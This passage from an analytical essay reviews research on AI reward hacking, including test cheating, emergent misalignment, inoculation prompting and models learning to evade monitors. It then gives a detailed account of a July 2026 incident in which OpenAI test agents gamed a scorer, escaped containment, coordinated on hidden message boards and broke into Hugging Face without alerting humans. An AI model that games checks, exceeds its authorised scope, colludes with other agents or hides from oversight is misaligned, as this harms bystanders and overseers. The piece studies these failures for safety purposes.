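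This remedy also suggests an explanation. The tests and the exploits were the same with and without the prompt, so the exploits alone can't have caused the wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny presume that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so rewarding it for what it regards as cheating strengthens those too. If the prompt permits the exploit, the model doesn't regard it as cheating, and the reward should not have this effect.

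If this is right, the hopeful conclusion of the previous section needs qualifying. The model's knowledge of human values makes it more useful, but also allows a faulty test to do damage elsewhere. A literal optimizer without the knowledge that cheating is wrong would have learned only the exploit. A small error in one indicator can change behavior that the indicator never measured, which is a reason for concern that neither the planning cases nor the usual fragility argument provides. But a sentence or two in the prompt largely prevented the damage, which fits poorly with the claim that such errors are nearly impossible to repair.

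Other evidence suggests that the spread is often weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on coding tests gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation. It did become more deceptive about tools during training, while an ordinary version became less so. Jose and Stastny's models had unusually strong encouragement to cheat, since they had hints and no honest way to pass. It is unclear how far the result applies to a model that encounters an occasional faulty test among thousands of sound ones.

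Inoculation prompting is also a less certain remedy than it first appeared. Jose and Stastny report that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried it on other models and measured no benefit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that it and two other remedies can leave the bad behavior in place but hidden. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and computer code with undisclosed security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone causes emergent misalignment. When a fifth of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they asked it to format its answers like code, 22 percent were misaligned. Similarly, after inoculation prompting, a prompt worded like the inoculation could bring the behavior back, even if it meant the opposite.

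Dubiński and colleagues used small, artificial datasets and trained their models on examples, not by reinforcement learning. The hidden misbehavior was rarer when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to how companies train. The researchers still consider the remedies worth using, but the results are a reason not to trust a model just because it does well on standard tests, which are another indicator.

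A model's own statements can mislead in the same way. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as useful and harmless. The model seemed convinced, since it defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits. Yet once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse in the other scenarios than models that had never seen the documents. We knew what the nail manager thought of his nails partly because his conduct fit that opinion, but a model's statement that an exploit was unwanted, or that it was fine, may have little to do with what drives its behavior.

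### An ordinary engineering fault?

Models usually do not cheat. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these METR eventually saw it cheat in every run. The rate may have been higher because the RE-Bench tasks were harder or because the model could read the whole scoring program. METR thinks it may have missed many cases. Even so, cheating seems to depend heavily on circumstances that developers can change.

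METR also called the cheating it had seen in 2025 relatively benign. The exploits were crude, the models described them openly, and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. That description fits less well after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. But as Marklund and colleagues accept, designers can typically stop reward hacking by changing the objective.

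Developers increasingly treat cheating as a fault to find and fix, as they would a security hole. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an example. The developers first added examples of proper conduct to the training data. They then had a separate AI agent search the coding tasks for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated the process until it could find no more. They continued to audit the model's behavior during training. To do the same, a Soviet ministry would have needed a separate staff of managers whose only job was to try to cheat each new quota before it took effect.

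Other repairs add a second kind of check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that combined an automatic check with a reward model, or with a language model that judges whether an answer does what the user meant. The added model uses extra memory and computing time and makes errors of its own, but an exploit that passes one check may well fail the other.

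Researchers need to count how often models cheat to see whether repairs work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect with certainty when a model uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but it does not directly measure the use of loopholes nobody has thought of.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that securing a task before training begins can't fully remove some exploits, because they depend on where the model chooses to look for information while it works. A model that searches for a published repair instead of finding the fault itself may still produce a good program. The test can't detect this, so developers also have to watch how the model works.

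METR advises against punishing every exploit the monitoring catches, for much the same reason Wentworth gave in the case of the executive and his error messages. It cites experiments in which models under strong pressure kept cheating and learned to evade the monitor. METR would prefer that developers use the monitor to find flaws in the tests and fix them, without penalizing the model for being caught.

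The engineering view is convincing as long as people can recognize an exploit. Today they usually can, although it may take an expert and a careful reading of the code. Bengio and colleagues fear a later stage, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that produces its reward and then has a reason to protect that control. In METR's tests, models altered the scoring programs, which is a very mild version of this. The changes lasted for one task, and the models did not try to keep the advantage afterwards. The tests show that models will interfere with a measurement when they can, but not that they will try to protect their ability to do so.

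For this reason, METR found the misbehavior of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. The model cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done, but OpenAI caught it and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR partly credits OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which makes the model less likely to disguise it. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehavior, because it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says that checking whether such a model had really improved would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators normally don't have before a release.

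## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: an AI correction loop in practice

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one running copy of a model, with its own task and tools. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it.

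According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI first named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. In its August report, OpenAI calls the second model a research prototype that it never intended to release. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on that prototype.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each task names one weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other route, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

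It is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited, so the test includes tasks that can't be solved by the permitted route. Its creators estimate that these make up 30 to 40 percent of the total. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed there.

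Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flags. They could have submitted them for full marks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also examine how they got each flag, so they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had not implemented. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues conclude seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked.

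OpenAI's report instead describes agents looking for solutions online. The two motives overlapped. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 percent seemed to care most about the scorer, and roughly 30 percent about solutions or records of earlier attempts. They did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The message board, with its coordinators, assignments and shared tools, resembled the informal economy that Soviet managers built around impossible plans. But the managers' deals at least moved steel to factories that needed it, while the agents were mostly working on ways to pass tests they believed could not be passed honestly.

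### A misspecified objective or a failure of containment?

The flag was a bad proxy because an agent could obtain it without showing the skill that OpenAI wanted to measure. But this flaw does not explain the attack. If the agents had known how crude the scorer was, they could have submitted their flags on the first night and would have had much less reason to target Hugging Face. Instead, they tried to get around the stricter scorer they assumed was in place, which was closer to what OpenAI wanted. Improving an indicator may therefore make a strong optimizer more dangerous if it is still trying to pass and cannot do so honestly.

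Training is a better place to look for the misspecified objective. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the same kinds of behavior in the prototype's predecessors and training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that had no way to set one, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents received a reward. Cheating and probing outside the task became more common during training runs that contributed to the prototype.

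OpenAI had also intentionally trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are useful qualities in ordinary work. In this test, these qualities kept agents working on impossible tasks and helped them recruit others.

Containment failed too. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, and it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability. If the isolation had worked, the agents would probably have spoiled only a test result, but the same training would still have left OpenAI with a model inclined to push against its limits.

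Some evidence suggests that milder measures would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its commercial software and instructions could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside its task, a much larger effect than METR saw when it told o3 not to cheat. But if one agent in twenty would otherwise break out, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten breakouts in a test with 20,000 agents, and one is enough if the agents share what they find.

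### What the agents knew

The models' written reasoning suggests that many considered what they were doing to be cheating, although Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they might not have. One agent noted that the user had authorized it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

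This knowledge seldom stopped them. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its access to them. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating people to gain access.

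A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some wrote that it was not their task or that they had no way to report it. In a group of 700 people, somebody would probably have told an outsider, so this is direct evidence for the concern, raised in the earlier comparison with corporations, that copies of one model might not restrain each other the way human staff would.

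Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to collect information for the others, so they were not simply maximizing their own scores either. Unlike Soviet managers, they shared their discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any trying to benefit without contributing. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which agents collaborated through an official tool. The nail manager and the literal optimizer would not have sacrificed their own results for strangers, so the agents' conduct is hard to explain with one fixed objective.

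The agents were not an especially competent organization either. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. In the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer it had imagined.

### From the first warnings to the shelved release

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the least flattering part of OpenAI's report, which is that the correction loop began well before the attack.

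| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared service, and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
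| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

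In China, fear kept officials from reporting the famine to their superiors. Neither report describes such fear at OpenAI, where bad news was evidently lost for other reasons. Staff had seen the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize its significance when they repaired the service in July. The company also says such behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

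OpenAI widened its response in August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. According to its post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

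Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

### Who found the fault, and who investigated it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company could not tell whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents' activity inside OpenAI set off OpenAI's own alarm, and its investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's.

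Chinese peasants were also the first to notice the planners' error, but they could do little about it. Hugging Face could shut the agents out, publish what it knew and report the attack to law enforcement. It also had the expertise to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. A small business or a hospital might have noticed the attack much later.

Hugging Face had some luck when many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they stopped. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the evidence because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers.

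Wijk and colleagues had far more access than outsiders usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke in depth with nine of its researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not investigate how training had produced the behavior or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

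Another weakness was that the volume of evidence forced the investigators to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Liu Shaoqi avoided this kind of problem in 1961 by going to Hunan to look for himself, but no person could have read all these transcripts in six days.

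According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations that go further, with outsiders tracing misbehavior to particular training runs and assessing whether the developer's remedies address the causes. This could take weeks or months. Even so, the public had two detailed accounts of the attack about six weeks after it ended, whereas China last officially corrected its 1958 harvest figure in 1979.

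### Fast correction and recurring faults

On a favourable reading, the correction loop worked. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within nine days of its start, withdrew the model mainly responsible five days later, and then accepted delays to its most important work. The Chinese government, by contrast, took more than two years to send large-scale relief. OpenAI could also lock away the prototype and compare new safeguards with a record of what had gone wrong. It says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

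Commercial interests did not prevent these decisions, though they may have influenced the timing. OpenAI resumed testing the day after it repaired the shared service in July. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. The reports do not show whether commercial pressure affected either choice. A company also has commercial reasons for caution, since customers may not want a model that attacks bystanders. Mao, by contrast, had staked his authority on the Great Leap, so admitting the error directly threatened that authority.

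The response looks less favourable when measured from 26 May. OpenAI took eight weeks from then to understand what its agents had done, and it needed evidence from the victim to confirm it. It had trained the prototype while agents had an improvised message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, but agents had new message boards within two days. On 19 July, agents running on yet another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to take control of the service again.

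These repairs dealt with particular routes and particular models, but the September incident and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that, after two months of work, the models still tended to look for another route. However, OpenAI stopped the September run itself and withheld the new model before the public could use it, which is an improvement on learning about an attack from its victim.

The episode was also an easy test of correction in one respect, because neither OpenAI's monitoring nor Hugging Face's had to deal with an AI that would foresee being shut down and have both a reason and the ability to prevent it. The fragility argument is about that kind of AI. The agents in this incident tried hard to deceive an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of the agents trying to hide from people, and OpenAI could shut down the prototype once it understood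 the problem.
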